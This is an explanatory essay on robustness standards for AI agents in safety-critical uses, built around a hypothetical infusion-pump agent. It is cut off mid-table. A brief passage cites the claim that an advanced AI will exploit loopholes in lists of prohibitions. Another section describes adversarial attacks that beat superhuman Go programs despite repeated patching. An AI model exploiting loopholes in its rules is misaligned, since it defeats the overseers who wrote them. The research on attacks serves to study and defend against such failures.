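# What robustness standard is appropriate for AI agents in safety-critical deployment

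## What does it mean for an agent to be robust?

Robustness is a system's capacity to keep a stated property, such as "never exceeds the safe dose", when conditions depart from normal. Engineers have long asked for it in bridges and aircraft. How much to ask of AI agents is a newer, practical question, because developers now build agents to drive cars, manage drug pumps and run industrial equipment, where a mistake can injure someone. Any such agent will make some mistakes. A regulator or a hospital could insist that the agent withstand every possible mistake before deployment, or only those that matter for safety where it is deployed.

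The glossary of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, adapts as it carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. The document covers general-purpose AI and excludes self-driving cars as too narrow, but a driving system also plans and acts, so it raises the same questions about robustness. Unlike a program that only answers questions, an agent changes the world it then has to deal with. If it raises the rate of a drug, it alters the next blood pressure it reads, so one bad step can spoil the information for the next.

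A deployment is safety-critical when a failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. The term describes how software is used, so the same language model could be safety-critical when it sets drug doses in a hospital but not when it answers questions about parking there.

Infusion pumps make a good working example. They push fluid, often carrying a drug, into a patient's vein at a chosen rate. More than 70% of hospital patients receive intravenous infusions, according to Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026) in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*. In *Infusion Pumps*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts fourteen Class I recalls, the class for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. The FDA links many of the reported events to deficiencies in design and engineering,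 not just to user mistakes. Today's "smart" pumps store safe dosing ranges for a library of drugs and, as *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* describes, alert the nurse when someone programs a dose outside them. An agent would go further and choose the rate. Most AI-enabled infusion systems are still prototypes, according to Ibrahim, Elkomy and colleagues (2026) in *Current status and future outlook of artificial intelligence and automation*, so the agent in this example is imagined. It works in adult intensive care, reads the patient's monitor, and adjusts a drug that raises blood pressure. Too little starves the organs of blood, and too much can damage the heart.

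### From fault to harm

"Fault", "error" and "failure" are near-synonyms in ordinary speech, but Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) gave them separate meanings in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. Two related terms are hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm, and harm, the injury or damage itself.

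A defect from the FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* shows how a fault can lead to harm. The fault is "key bounce", in which the pump registers a single key press as several, and it may have no effect for months. Then a nurse types a rate of 10 mL per hour and the pump registers 100. The wrong number in the pump's memory is the error, and no drug has reached the patient yet. The failure occurs when the infusion starts and the pump delivers 100 mL per hour. The patient is now receiving ten times the intended amount of drug, which is a hazard. If this goes on long enough to injure the heart, that injury is the harm.

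A raw count of errors is a poor measure of danger, because the chain can break at any link. The drug library may raise an alert before the infusion starts, or the nurse may glance at the display and stop it within seconds. If the bag holds plain saline, a minute at the wrong rate may do no harm. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of the system, because redundancy catches them or the system overwrites the bad value before using it.

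The chain also runs from one system to the next, since a component's failure is a fault for whatever depends on it. Suppose a nurse enters a patient's weight in pounds where the agent expects kilograms, a mix-up that also appears on the FDA list. A 70 kg patient is recorded as weighing 154 kg, and an agent that doses by weight will give 2.2 times too much, even though its arithmetic is correct. Whether the agent has failed depends on what its designers asked of it. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service can fail because it breaks its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. "Dose by the recorded weight" is a specification of the second kind. A University of York project on autonomous infusion in intensive care recommended analysing hazards at the level of the clinical pathway or clinical system. The weight mix-up suggests why,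 since someone who tested the agent alone would find nothing wrong with it.

### Four things a claim of robustness must state

Published definitions of robustness tend to be broad. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes robust systems as ones that keep behaving as intended "under a broad range of circumstances", including unfamiliar inputs and adversarial ones, which are designed to make the system fail. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, uses an international definition that refers to "a variety of circumstances". These definitions are reasonable descriptions of an aim, but nobody could test a system against them, because they don't specify which circumstances count or how much performance may drop before the system is no longer robust.

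*Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on how to assess robustness under the European Union's AI Act, splits the idea into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and adds thresholds that depend on where the system works. The rule that Avižienis and colleagues give for specifications is close to this: state the acceptable frequency and severity of failures, for named classes of faults, in a given environment of use. Put together, these come to four blanks that a claim of robustness has to fill. For the pump agent, a hospital might fill them like this (the figures are illustrative, and a real hospital would have to argue for its own):

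| To be stated | An answer for the pump agent |
|---|---|
| Property | The patient never receives more than the prescribed maximum dose, and the infusion never stops without a nurse knowing |
| Disturbances | Key bounce, weight in the wrong units, late or missing monitor readings, blocked tubing, a failing battery, an alarm that nobody hears |
| Operating domain | Adults in intensive care, drugs in the pump's library, a working monitor, a nurse on the unit |
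| Tolerance | At most one breach in ten million hours of infusion; an excess under 10% that lasts less than a minute does not count |

How each blank is filled in changes the claim. Without the second half of the property, an agent that shuts the pump off at the first odd reading would count as perfectly robust, since it never overdoses anyone. It would also be dangerous, because this patient needs the drug to keep flowing. Avižienis and colleagues point out that safety and availability (readiness to deliver the service) can conflict. A designer who specifies only one of them has prioritized it over the other without noticing.

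People also choose the list of disturbances. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes robustness analysis as measuring how small perturbations affect a system, and notes that the results depend strictly on what people mean by "small" and "perturbation". Even random test inputs come from a range that somebody picked. The white paper also distinguishes local robustness from global robustness, which accounts for several deviations in combination. Combinations matter a good deal in hospitals. In one of the FDA's examples, a patient returns from a walk and forgets to plug in the infusion pump, nobody notices the low-battery alarm because its volume is set too low, and the pump switches off. A pump could pass a separate test for each of those mishaps and still stop in the middle of an infusion when they occur together.

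The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system is permitted and expected to work. The term comes from driving, where the "operational design domain" is the set of conditions engineers designed a vehicle or feature for, with limits on things such as weather, place and time of day. Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle must drive safely within those limits. It must also detect when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing control back to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. A car can often pull over, but for the pump agent, stopping the drug may itself be the catastrophe, so its safe state is more likely to be holding the last rate a nurse approved and calling a nurse. NIST likewise treats minimising potential harm to people in unexpected settings as part of robustness. So a system may have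 to perform fully inside its domain and meet a lower but still definite standard outside it.

Tolerance is the part that people most often leave unspecified. It covers how often a breach may happen and how bad it may be. In *Lost in Vagueness*, the tolerance is expected to be tighter where the risk is higher, as in clinical decisions. Stating it as a number helps people see what they are accepting. For example, a thousand pumps running day and night accumulate 8.76 million hours a year, so a large hospital group that tolerated one breach in ten million hours would be accepting roughly one overdose or silent stoppage a year. A tolerance can also be a comparison, as when a regulator asks that an automated system be at least as safe as a specified human operator (the human-equivalence standard).

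### Reliability is a different thing

Reliability is how often a system performs correctly under a fixed set of conditions and, in the definition that NIST quotes, over a given period of time. Robustness concerns how the system performs when those conditions change.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses a car to illustrate the contrast in the discussion under *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. Engineers can make a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry, indoor track. In cold rain, the same car might be 10% reliable, or 0%. The 99.99% figure is accurate, but it applies only to the track.

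The failure between track and road is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which people trained or tested a system and those it encounters in use. Distribution shift can occur even within the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is permitted to operate. If a manufacturer includes rain in a car's operating domain but never tests the car in rain, the car encounters a distribution shift on the first wet day. Byrnes argues that when the test environment differs systematically from the real one, only a deep understanding of how the system works can justify applying results from one to the other.

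The car also shows how an average can mislead. Let $p(s)$ be the chance of failure in situation $s$, and $w(s)$ the share of all trips that take place in that situation. The average-case failure rate is $\sum_s w(s)\,p(s)$. The worst-case rate is $\max_s p(s)$, the chance of failure in the least favourable situation under consideration. Suppose that cold rain accounts for 1% of trips, and that the car completes 10% of those and 99.99% of the rest. Its average reliability is then 0.99 × 0.9999 + 0.01 × 0.10, or about 99.1%. In a town where cold rain accounts for 30% of trips, the same car's average reliability is only 73%. Its worst-case failure rate is 90% in both places.

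Averages also hide differences in severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall score for agents because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still average a good score. The paper instead treats any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint.

Worst-case figures also have a weakness, because they depend entirely on which situations someone chose to include. The car's worst case is excellent if the list omits rain, but no car passes if the list includes a simultaneous loss of brakes, steering and all sensors.

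Usage is not settled. Rabanser and colleagues count robustness as one part of reliability, and so does the existing standard ISO/IEC 25059, according to a draft standard from the international bodies ISO/IEC. The classification matters little, but using separate words helps keep a buyer who hears "99.99% reliable" from wrongly assuming the figure covers performance in rain.

### Two standards

The every-error standard requires that an agent never fail on any possible input or in any possible situation. The relevant-error standard requires that it withstand, to a stated tolerance, the errors that could cause serious harm in situations it may meet. In both names, "error" means something going wrong in the agent's inputs or actions, not the narrower sense of a bad internal state.

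The first reason for the every-error standard is that lists of errors leave things out. A specification can itself contain faults, and Avižienis and colleagues single out omissions in describing the environment or in choosing which faults to guard against. A team that never thought about sticky keys would leave key bounce off its list, and its pump would pass every listed test without being tested for key bounce. Omissions may matter more with a capable agent, because it can search for them. Byrnes argues that an advanced AI told to obey the letter of a list of prohibitions will find and exploit loopholes, however long the list grows. The every-error standard avoids these omissions because it doesn't rely on a list.

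But requirements compete with each other for money and attention. Making the pump agent's shift notes immune to spelling mistakes takes effort away from getting the dose right. NIST likewise advises taking into account that some types of failure cause greater harm than others, and giving priority to limiting the damage. An unjustifiably strict requirement can even make a project fail. Avižienis and colleagues list such requirements, along with omissions, among the faults a specification can have. Their example is AAS, a planned overhaul of the computers behind US air traffic control. The original terms allowed a complete outage of 3 seconds a year. The new contract of 1994 allowed 5 minutes, a hundred times as much. The project as a whole failed in development, wasting $1.5 billion.

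The relevant-error standard does not claim to cover everything, but it can require good performance in the worst case, not only on average. A hospital can demand that the pump agent hold its dose limit under the worst combination of disturbances on the list, and can set the tolerance as low as it likes. The "situations it may meet" can include ones outside the agent's operating domain, since patients get moved and monitors fail, and the agent has to cope with those too.

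As Byrnes describes it, high-reliability engineering already involves selecting the conditions a system must handle. Engineers understand what the system should do "in every situation that you care about", and which temperatures, loads and adversaries it must survive. Byrnes doubts that anyone could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs companies, because nobody knows in advance what it should do on a given day. The pump agent is much closer to the sensors and bridges for which the method works, because people know what a safe dose is and can say where the pump will be.

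They can also move it. According to the University of York guidance, developers who cannot show that a vehicle is safe enough within its defined conditions may need to restrict those conditions further. A hospital could likewise stop using the agent for patients in transit, or for drugs with a narrow margin between a useful dose and a dangerous one. The wider the domain an agent is meant to cover, the less room there is to restrict it. *Road Vehicles*, an international standard for describing operating domains, lists the domain as unlimited for a car at level 5, the top of the driving-automation scale, which means the car can operate everywhere. In that case, the two robustness standards require nearly the same range of situations to be covered, and they differ mainly in which failures count and how often one may happen.

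## Can any agent be robust to every possible error?

Taken literally, the every-error standard covers every input an agent could receive, and even the pump agent has far too many possible inputs to check. If it reads the patient's blood pressure once a minute as a whole number from 0 to 300, there are $301^{60}$ possible sequences of readings in one hour, a number with 149 digits.

Engineers can't test every possible input individually, so they have two options. They can search for the inputs on which the system does worst and train it on those, or they can prove that a property holds across a whole region of inputs. Researchers have taken both approaches furthest with image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "dog" to a picture. The results suggest that no agent with a nontrivial task will fully meet the standard, although some individual properties can hold for every input.

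### Training against the worst case

Adversarial inputs can look harmless to a person. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that labels a photograph of an elephant correctly, then labels it a clock after a change that a person might dismiss as noise. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), changes this damaging take little computation to produce but rarely occur by chance. They matter because they show how badly a network can fail in the worst case.

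The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate such inputs during training and teach the network to label them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as a formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,W(x,\, y;\, \theta)\,\big], \qquad \text{where}\quad W(x,\, y;\, \theta) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)$$

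Here $x$ is an image and $y$ is its correct label. The perturbation $\delta$ is a change to the pixels, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The loss $L$ grows as the network's answer gets worse, and $\theta$ is the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The "max" selects the allowed change that does the most damage, and $W$ is the resulting loss. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of $W$ over images and labels drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of cases the network is meant for, and the "min" means choosing the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

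In practice, the training program takes an image, calculates which pixel changes raise the loss fastest, and changes the pixels slightly in that direction. If the altered image falls outside $\mathcal{S}$, the program moves it back inside. After several such steps, the program adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered image, then moves on to the next image.

If the loss were near zero for every allowed perturbation, no allowed attack could succeed, and Mądry and colleagues reasonably call that a guarantee. But it covers only $\mathcal{S}$. For the pump agent, $\mathcal{S}$ might contain every blood pressure reading within 5 mmHg of the true one. The guarantee would then not cover a disconnected sensor that reads zero. Someone also has to define $\mathcal{S}$ before training starts, so the formula still depends on the list that the every-error standard was supposed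 to make unnecessary.

Even inside the set, the guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. Training searches for the worst perturbation but may miss it, so it minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues point out. The resulting network resists the attacks its developers tried, but not necessarily others in the set.

Outside the set, robust classifiers can go wrong on pictures that people find fairly easy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four adversarially trained classifiers on 1,008 pictures, made with an image generator so that pairs of the classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On pictures designed to set it against another model, each classifier matched an individual's choice about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), no better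 than chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched the individual's at least 85% of the time. Some low scores were inevitable, since two classifiers that disagree can't both match the same person. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

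### How far the defences have got

Researchers report two kinds of robust accuracy. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under a set of attacks. Certified robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation up to a stated size would change the label. For a given classifier and perturbation size, the true robust accuracy lies between the two, because attacks can miss perturbations that change the label and proofs can fail to cover images that are robust (*LiST*, 2026).

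One way to get such a proof is to limit how sensitive the network is. A network has a Lipschitz constant of $K$ if its scores never change by more than $K$ times the change in the input. Let $s_1$ be the score of the winning label and $s_2$ the score of the runner-up. Then no perturbation smaller than

$$\frac{s_1 - s_2}{K\sqrt{2}}$$

can change the winner, where the size of a perturbation is its total distance: square the change in each colour value, add up the squares and take the square root. With $K = 1$, a picture that scores 0.9 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat" is safe against any change smaller than about 0.35.

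The attack-tested results in the table come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 robust models, the newest from 2024. The certified results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet contains photographs in a thousand classes.

| Images | Allowed change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Evidence |
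|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in each colour value | 93.6% | 75.28% | Attacks (Bunzel) |
| ImageNet | 4/255 in each colour value | 78.80% | 62.12% | Attacks (Bunzel) |
| CIFAR-10 | Total distance of 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Proof (Hu and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10 | Total distance of 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Proof (Hu and colleagues) |
| ImageNet | Total distance of 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Proof (Hu and colleagues) |
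| ImageNet | Total distance of 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Proof (Hu and colleagues) |

For comparison, the best ordinary classifiers in Bunzel's survey reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

The attack rows and the proof rows measure the size of a change differently, so they are not directly comparable. A limit of 8/255 lets every colour value in the picture move by 8 steps out of 255. A total distance of 36/255 would let one value move by 36 steps, but if the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, each moves by less than one step. Most of the changes that the proofs cover would be invisible, yet on ImageNet the best certified classifier gives a correct and provably stable answer for only 41.2% of photographs.

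A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. Brau and colleagues note that if a classifier labels a dog "cat" by a wide margin, the certificate guarantees only that the classifier will label every nearby picture "cat" too.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification starts with a property and a region of inputs. A solver then either proves that the property holds at every point in the region or produces a counterexample, though some solvers may return "unknown" instead.

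The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers trained 45 small neural networks as a compact replacement for a very large table of advice for different situations. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance and bearing of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

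In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked these networks with a solver called Reluplex. One property they checked was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is almost straight ahead and approaching. The region they checked covered distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and bearings within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, with further limits on heading and speed. The solver proved that no input in that region broke the property in any of the networks tested for it. For a different property, it found an input on which one network gave the wrong advice. Engineers can use such counterexamples to retrain the network.

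The successful proof holds for every input in its region, which no amount of test flying could establish. It doesn't cover an aircraft 1,900 feet away, and it doesn't show that the recommended turn avoids a collision or that the sensor measures the distance correctly. Someone would have to state and prove each of those separately.

Size is the other obstacle. The networks consist of simple units that are either on or off for a given input, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 of them, so there are up to $2^{300}$ on-off patterns. A good solver rules out most of these without checking each one. But Brau and colleagues recount that Katz and colleagues also proved complete verification of this common type of network to be NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known method grows very rapidly with network size. The largest classifier in the table is much larger than an ACAS Xu network,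 with about two billion parameters.

The hardest problem is defining the inputs to check, and a faster solver would not remove it. "Almost straight ahead" is easy to write as a range of bearings, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels are a pedestrian, which is why the neural network is needed.

### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go looks like a promising place to aim for perfection. The rules settle which moves are legal and who has won, the board is finite, and a perfect strategy exists in principle. The best programs have long been far stronger than any human.

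*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described an adversary, a program trained solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a threat that KataGo badly misjudged. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to do the same thing without a computer and convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs.

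KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others, each time training new adversaries against the defended program. With the added positions, KataGo never lost to the original adversary, but further training brought that adversary's win rate back up to 92%. Another adversary won 91% of games with an unrelated trick that makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones, after using 6% as much computing as KataGo's own training.

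The researchers then alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program could usually beat every adversary it had trained against, but a new adversary won 81% of games using less than 5% of the defender's computing. Ring attacks also beat a version of KataGo with a different neural network design. Letting the program examine more positions before each move made it harder to beat, but one adversary still won 42% of games against the nine-round program when the program examined 65,536 positions per move.

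Unlike ordinary opponents, these adversaries could query the program's network as often as they liked, so their win rates don't predict how often KataGo would lose in normal play. They are still strong evidence against the idea that patching known errors eventually leaves none. Each patch worked against the attack it was made for, but new attacks then exploited the same weakness in a slightly different form, which human players find no harder to handle. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it is a favourable setting for robustness. It has few legal moves at each turn and no built-in conflict between playing well and playing robustly, advantages that an agent driving a car or working in a hospital doesn't have.

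In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini estimated that over nine thousand papers in ten years had made very limited progress on adversarial images. Defences for language models need the same adaptive testing as defences for images, in which attackers who know how a defence works design new attacks against it. Carlini expects the results to be harder to judge for language models because nobody can define precisely what counts as a failure.

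### People fail too

Human operators would not be robust to every possible error either. Altered images can fool them, although this usually takes a larger change than fooling an image classifier does. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used robust classifiers to design changes to animal photographs. They showed people each altered photograph for a fifth of a second and asked them to pick one of nine categories. When the altered photographs were a total distance of 30 from the originals, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong answer, people gave it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

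A distance of 30 is large compared with the others in the table. Spread evenly over a photograph of the size used, it changes each colour value by about 20 steps out of 255. But it is well below the typical distance between two different ImageNet pictures, which *Ironing Out the Squiggles* puts at about 130. Fooling people took a change roughly twice as strong as fooling the robust classifiers did, and changes designed to fool ordinary classifiers had almost no effect on people.

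Veerabadran and colleagues looked for effects from subtler changes. In three experiments, each with nearly 400 people, participants saw two almost identical versions of one picture for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In two of the experiments, the picture showed something else. Participants chose the version that the researchers had altered to look more cat-like to a neural network about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The bias is small and appeared in a forced choice, so it is weak evidence that people misidentify what such pictures show. An earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and machines on adversarial images fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for factors such as the choice of pictures and answer options.

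Failures of attention are a more serious problem for humans. People often miss things in plain view when they are concentrating on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. For *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, researchers asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules and put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last of five scans. Twenty didn't report it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

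*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a test similar to the gorilla study, but with a real medical finding. Fifty radiologists screened chest scans for lung nodules, and 33 failed to report a large breast mass in the final scan. The review also mentions a simulated traffic stop in which a third of experienced police officers and 58% of trainees missed a gun on the dashboard. Hults and colleagues warn that many of the medical studies are small and can't separate inattentional blindness from other reasons for missing something, though they add that the cause makes no difference to the patient.

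Expertise seems to do little to stop people from missing unexpected things. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) pooled 14 studies with 1,153 people and found that 56% of experts missed the unexpected item, compared with 62% of novices, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023), professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. Robson and Tangen think this probably reflects skill, because experts work by filtering out irrelevant information.

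People do much better when they know what to look for. In a study that Hults and colleagues cite, neuroradiologists doing routine readings missed the lesions in 21 of 60 patients known to have them. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. A list of dangers will always be incomplete, but someone without a list may miss more.

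### What the pursuit costs

The clearest drawback of robustness is lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. All 186 robust models in Bunzel's survey did worse on unaltered images than the best ordinary model. Part of that gap comes from differences in model design, but on ImageNet, robust models were still 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average than ordinary models of the same design.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a share $p$ of images has been attacked, and that the best ordinary ImageNet classifier gets all of those wrong. It and the most robust classifier are then right equally often when

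$$0.910\,(1-p) = 0.788\,(1-p) + 0.621\,p$$

which gives $p \approx 0.16$. So unless attackers tamper with about one image in six, adversarial training adds more mistakes than it removes. A hospital might still accept the trade if the attacked cases were the deadly ones, but then it is weighing errors by their consequences, which the every-error standard doesn't do. The cost may also shrink with time. The average robust ImageNet model went from 62.6% on unaltered images in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, and at least one model on the same leaderboard slightly outperformed its ordinary counterpart.

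Limiting an agent's sensitivity to errors also limits its response to real changes. Suppose the pump agent's designers ensure that a change of 1 mmHg in the blood pressure reading never changes the drug rate by more than 0.1 mL per hour. A reading that is wrong by 10 mmHg can then shift the rate by at most 1 mL per hour, on every possible input. But if the patient's pressure really falls by 40 mmHg, the agent can add only 4 mL per hour, even if the patient needs 8. The same limit applies to false and real drops because the agent can't tell them apart by size.

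Designers can also make an agent stop or refuse whenever something looks unusual. Suppose the pump agent hands over to a nurse at every suspicious reading, and its check wrongly flags one reading in a thousand. At one reading a minute, that makes about 1.4 false handovers per patient per day, or 29 a day on a 20-bed unit. Nurses who answer that many false calls may be slow to answer a real one. Likewise, a language model that refuses any question with a conceivable harmful use will turn away a nurse who asks for the maximum safe dose. An agent that acted only when it had a certificate would often be idle. With the best certified ImageNet classifier, it would act correctly on 41.2% of photographs.

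### Properties that hold on every input

Defenders of the every-error standard can reasonably reply that these failures concern whole tasks, such as labelling any photograph or beating any opponent. A single property can be far simpler than the whole task, and a designer can sometimes guarantee it absolutely.

The maximum dose is an example. The hospital can put a few lines of ordinary code between the agent and the pump, so that when the agent asks for a rate $a$, the pump receives

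$$r = \min(a,\; r_{\max})$$

The command $r$ never exceeds $r_{\max}$, whatever $a$ is. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent works or what it was trained on, and it holds even if an attacker controls every output of the agent, provided the attacker can't alter the limiter. The every-error standard is easy to meet for this property, so a weaker standard would be hard to justify.

But the guarantee covers only the command sent to the pump, not the dose the patient receives. If the limiter calculates $r_{\max}$ from a weight in the wrong units, the cap is wrong. If the pump's motor runs fast, the patient receives too much of the drug even when the command is correct. The method also works only for properties that the designer can express in quantities the system measures or controls. A car's speed limit meets this condition, but "never hit a pedestrian" depends on recognising pedestrians,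 which brings back the problems of image classifiers.

The cap also can't keep the drug flowing. The designer could add a minimum rate, but software can't push fluid through a blocked tube. Between the two limits, the right rate depends on the patient, and the agent can still choose a harmful one. Narrowing the limits rules out more harmful rates, but also more of the good ones that were the reason for using an agent. The hospital still has to decide which wrong rates between the limits are dangerous enough to guard against, and how rare they must be.

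## What standards do human operators and automated systems already have to meet?

A hospital that has to decide which wrong rates matter, and how rare they must be, can look to aviation and nuclear power, which faced the same question long ago. These industries set very different standards for operators and equipment. A US reactor operator can get a fifth of the written exam wrong and still receive a licence. An aircraft manufacturer has to argue that a failure that would destroy the aircraft will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

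### Licensing a person

In the United States, an airline captain needs an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes at least 1,500 hours of flying, a written test and a practical test with an examiner. The practical test has stated tolerances. In a steep turn, for example, the candidate must stay within 100 feet of the starting altitude and 10 knots of the starting speed. Under the standard airline rules, a captain must also pass a proficiency check every year, usually in a simulator, and complete another check or a training session in between.

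The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US reactor operators in much the same way. A candidate sits a written exam of 75 questions with a pass mark of 80%, then takes an operating test in a simulator and in the plant. The licence covers a named plant and lasts six years. During that time, the operator takes an operating test every year and a written exam at least every two years, has a medical exam every two years, and must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep active status.

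Both exams test only a small part of the job. NRC regulations call for a "representative selection" of questions on the written exam and an operating test that samples from thirteen kinds of task. The examiner watches a few scenarios, not every combination of failed pumps and misleading gauges, and presumes that a candidate who handles those few well is competent in general. The written exam alone would not justify much confidence in a low error rate. A candidate who would get 3% of all possible questions wrong has about a one-in-ten chance of answering all 75 exam questions correctly, since $0.97^{75} \approx 0.10$. Most of the confidence has to come from long training, supervised experience, and the belief that a person who understands a system will apply that understanding to cases they haven't seen.

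Pilots must be medically fit as well as competent, because a skilled pilot can still have a heart attack. In *The annual incapacitation rate of commercial pilots*, Evans and Radcliffe (2012) explain that the examining doctor checks that the pilot is physically able to do the job, in emergencies as well as routine flying, and estimates the risk that the pilot will become incapacitated before the medical certificate runs out. British pilots must not fly if they suspect they are unfit, and must report any illness that lasts 21 days or more. In 2004, 700 of the 16,145 UK professional pilots, or 4.3%, were temporarily unfit to fly at some point. *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation* describes a checklist that pilots use to assess themselves before a flight, which covers illness, medication, stress, alcohol, fatigue and eating.

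Aviation medicine once had something close to an every-error standard for people. According to *Assessing aeromedical risk* (Gray, Bron and colleagues, 2019), early medical standards aimed to remove anyone with an identifiable medical risk, often with little or no supporting evidence. Aviation lost so many experienced crew this way that authorities began to write exceptions. Gray and colleagues instead recommend weighing the likelihood of a medical event against its consequences. In their sample scheme, the acceptable risk of sudden total incapacitation is below 0.5% a year for a pilot, or up to 1% with restrictions, but may be as high as 2% for cabin crew, because their collapse doesn't endanger the flight.

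### Putting a number on human error

Nuclear risk analysts have to estimate how often a reactor might suffer a serious accident, and operators' mistakes are part of that estimate. They use human error probabilities, meaning the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make one. The classic source is the handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the NRC in 1983. It sets out THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, in which an analyst breaks a task into steps, looks up a probability for each, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and combines the results. Some of its basic values are:

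| Error | Probability |
|---|---|
| Misreading a digital display | 0.001 |
| Misreading a dial | 0.003 |
| Skipping a step in a long written procedure with no boxes to tick | 0.01 |
| Missing a colleague's error while checking their work against written instructions | 0.1 |
| Control-room team fails to diagnose an abnormal event within 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| The same team fails to diagnose it within 30 minutes | 0.001 |

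The failure rates in the last two rows differ by a factor of a hundred, although the operators are the same. A rate such as one failure in a thousand therefore means little unless we also know how much time the operators had.

SPAR-H, a method that David Gertman and colleagues published for the NRC in 2005, is quicker to use. It starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action, then multiplies each by factors for eight conditions, including available time, stress, training and the quality of procedures. Suppose an operator has to work out which valve has stuck and then close another one. High stress doubles both probabilities, and a moderately complex problem doubles the diagnosis probability again, which makes them 0.04 for diagnosis and 0.002 for action. The chance of failing at either step is then about 0.042, or one in 24.

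These numbers are rough because Swain and Guttmann had little data and relied heavily on judgement. They often gave uncertainty ranges of a factor of three to ten in either direction. But even if the true failure rates are ten times lower, a trained person under pressure fails at a hard task far more often than regulators allow for critical equipment.

### One failure in a billion hours

For large aircraft, US regulation ties how often a failure may happen to how bad it would be. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) is the current version of the rule, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains one way to comply with it. (The FAA is the Federal Aviation Administration.) The guidance gives these limits, as average probabilities per flight hour:

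| Class of failure | What it does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduces safety margins or adds a little to the crew's work | About $10^{-3}$ |
| Major | Significantly reduces safety margins, possibly with injuries | About $10^{-5}$ |
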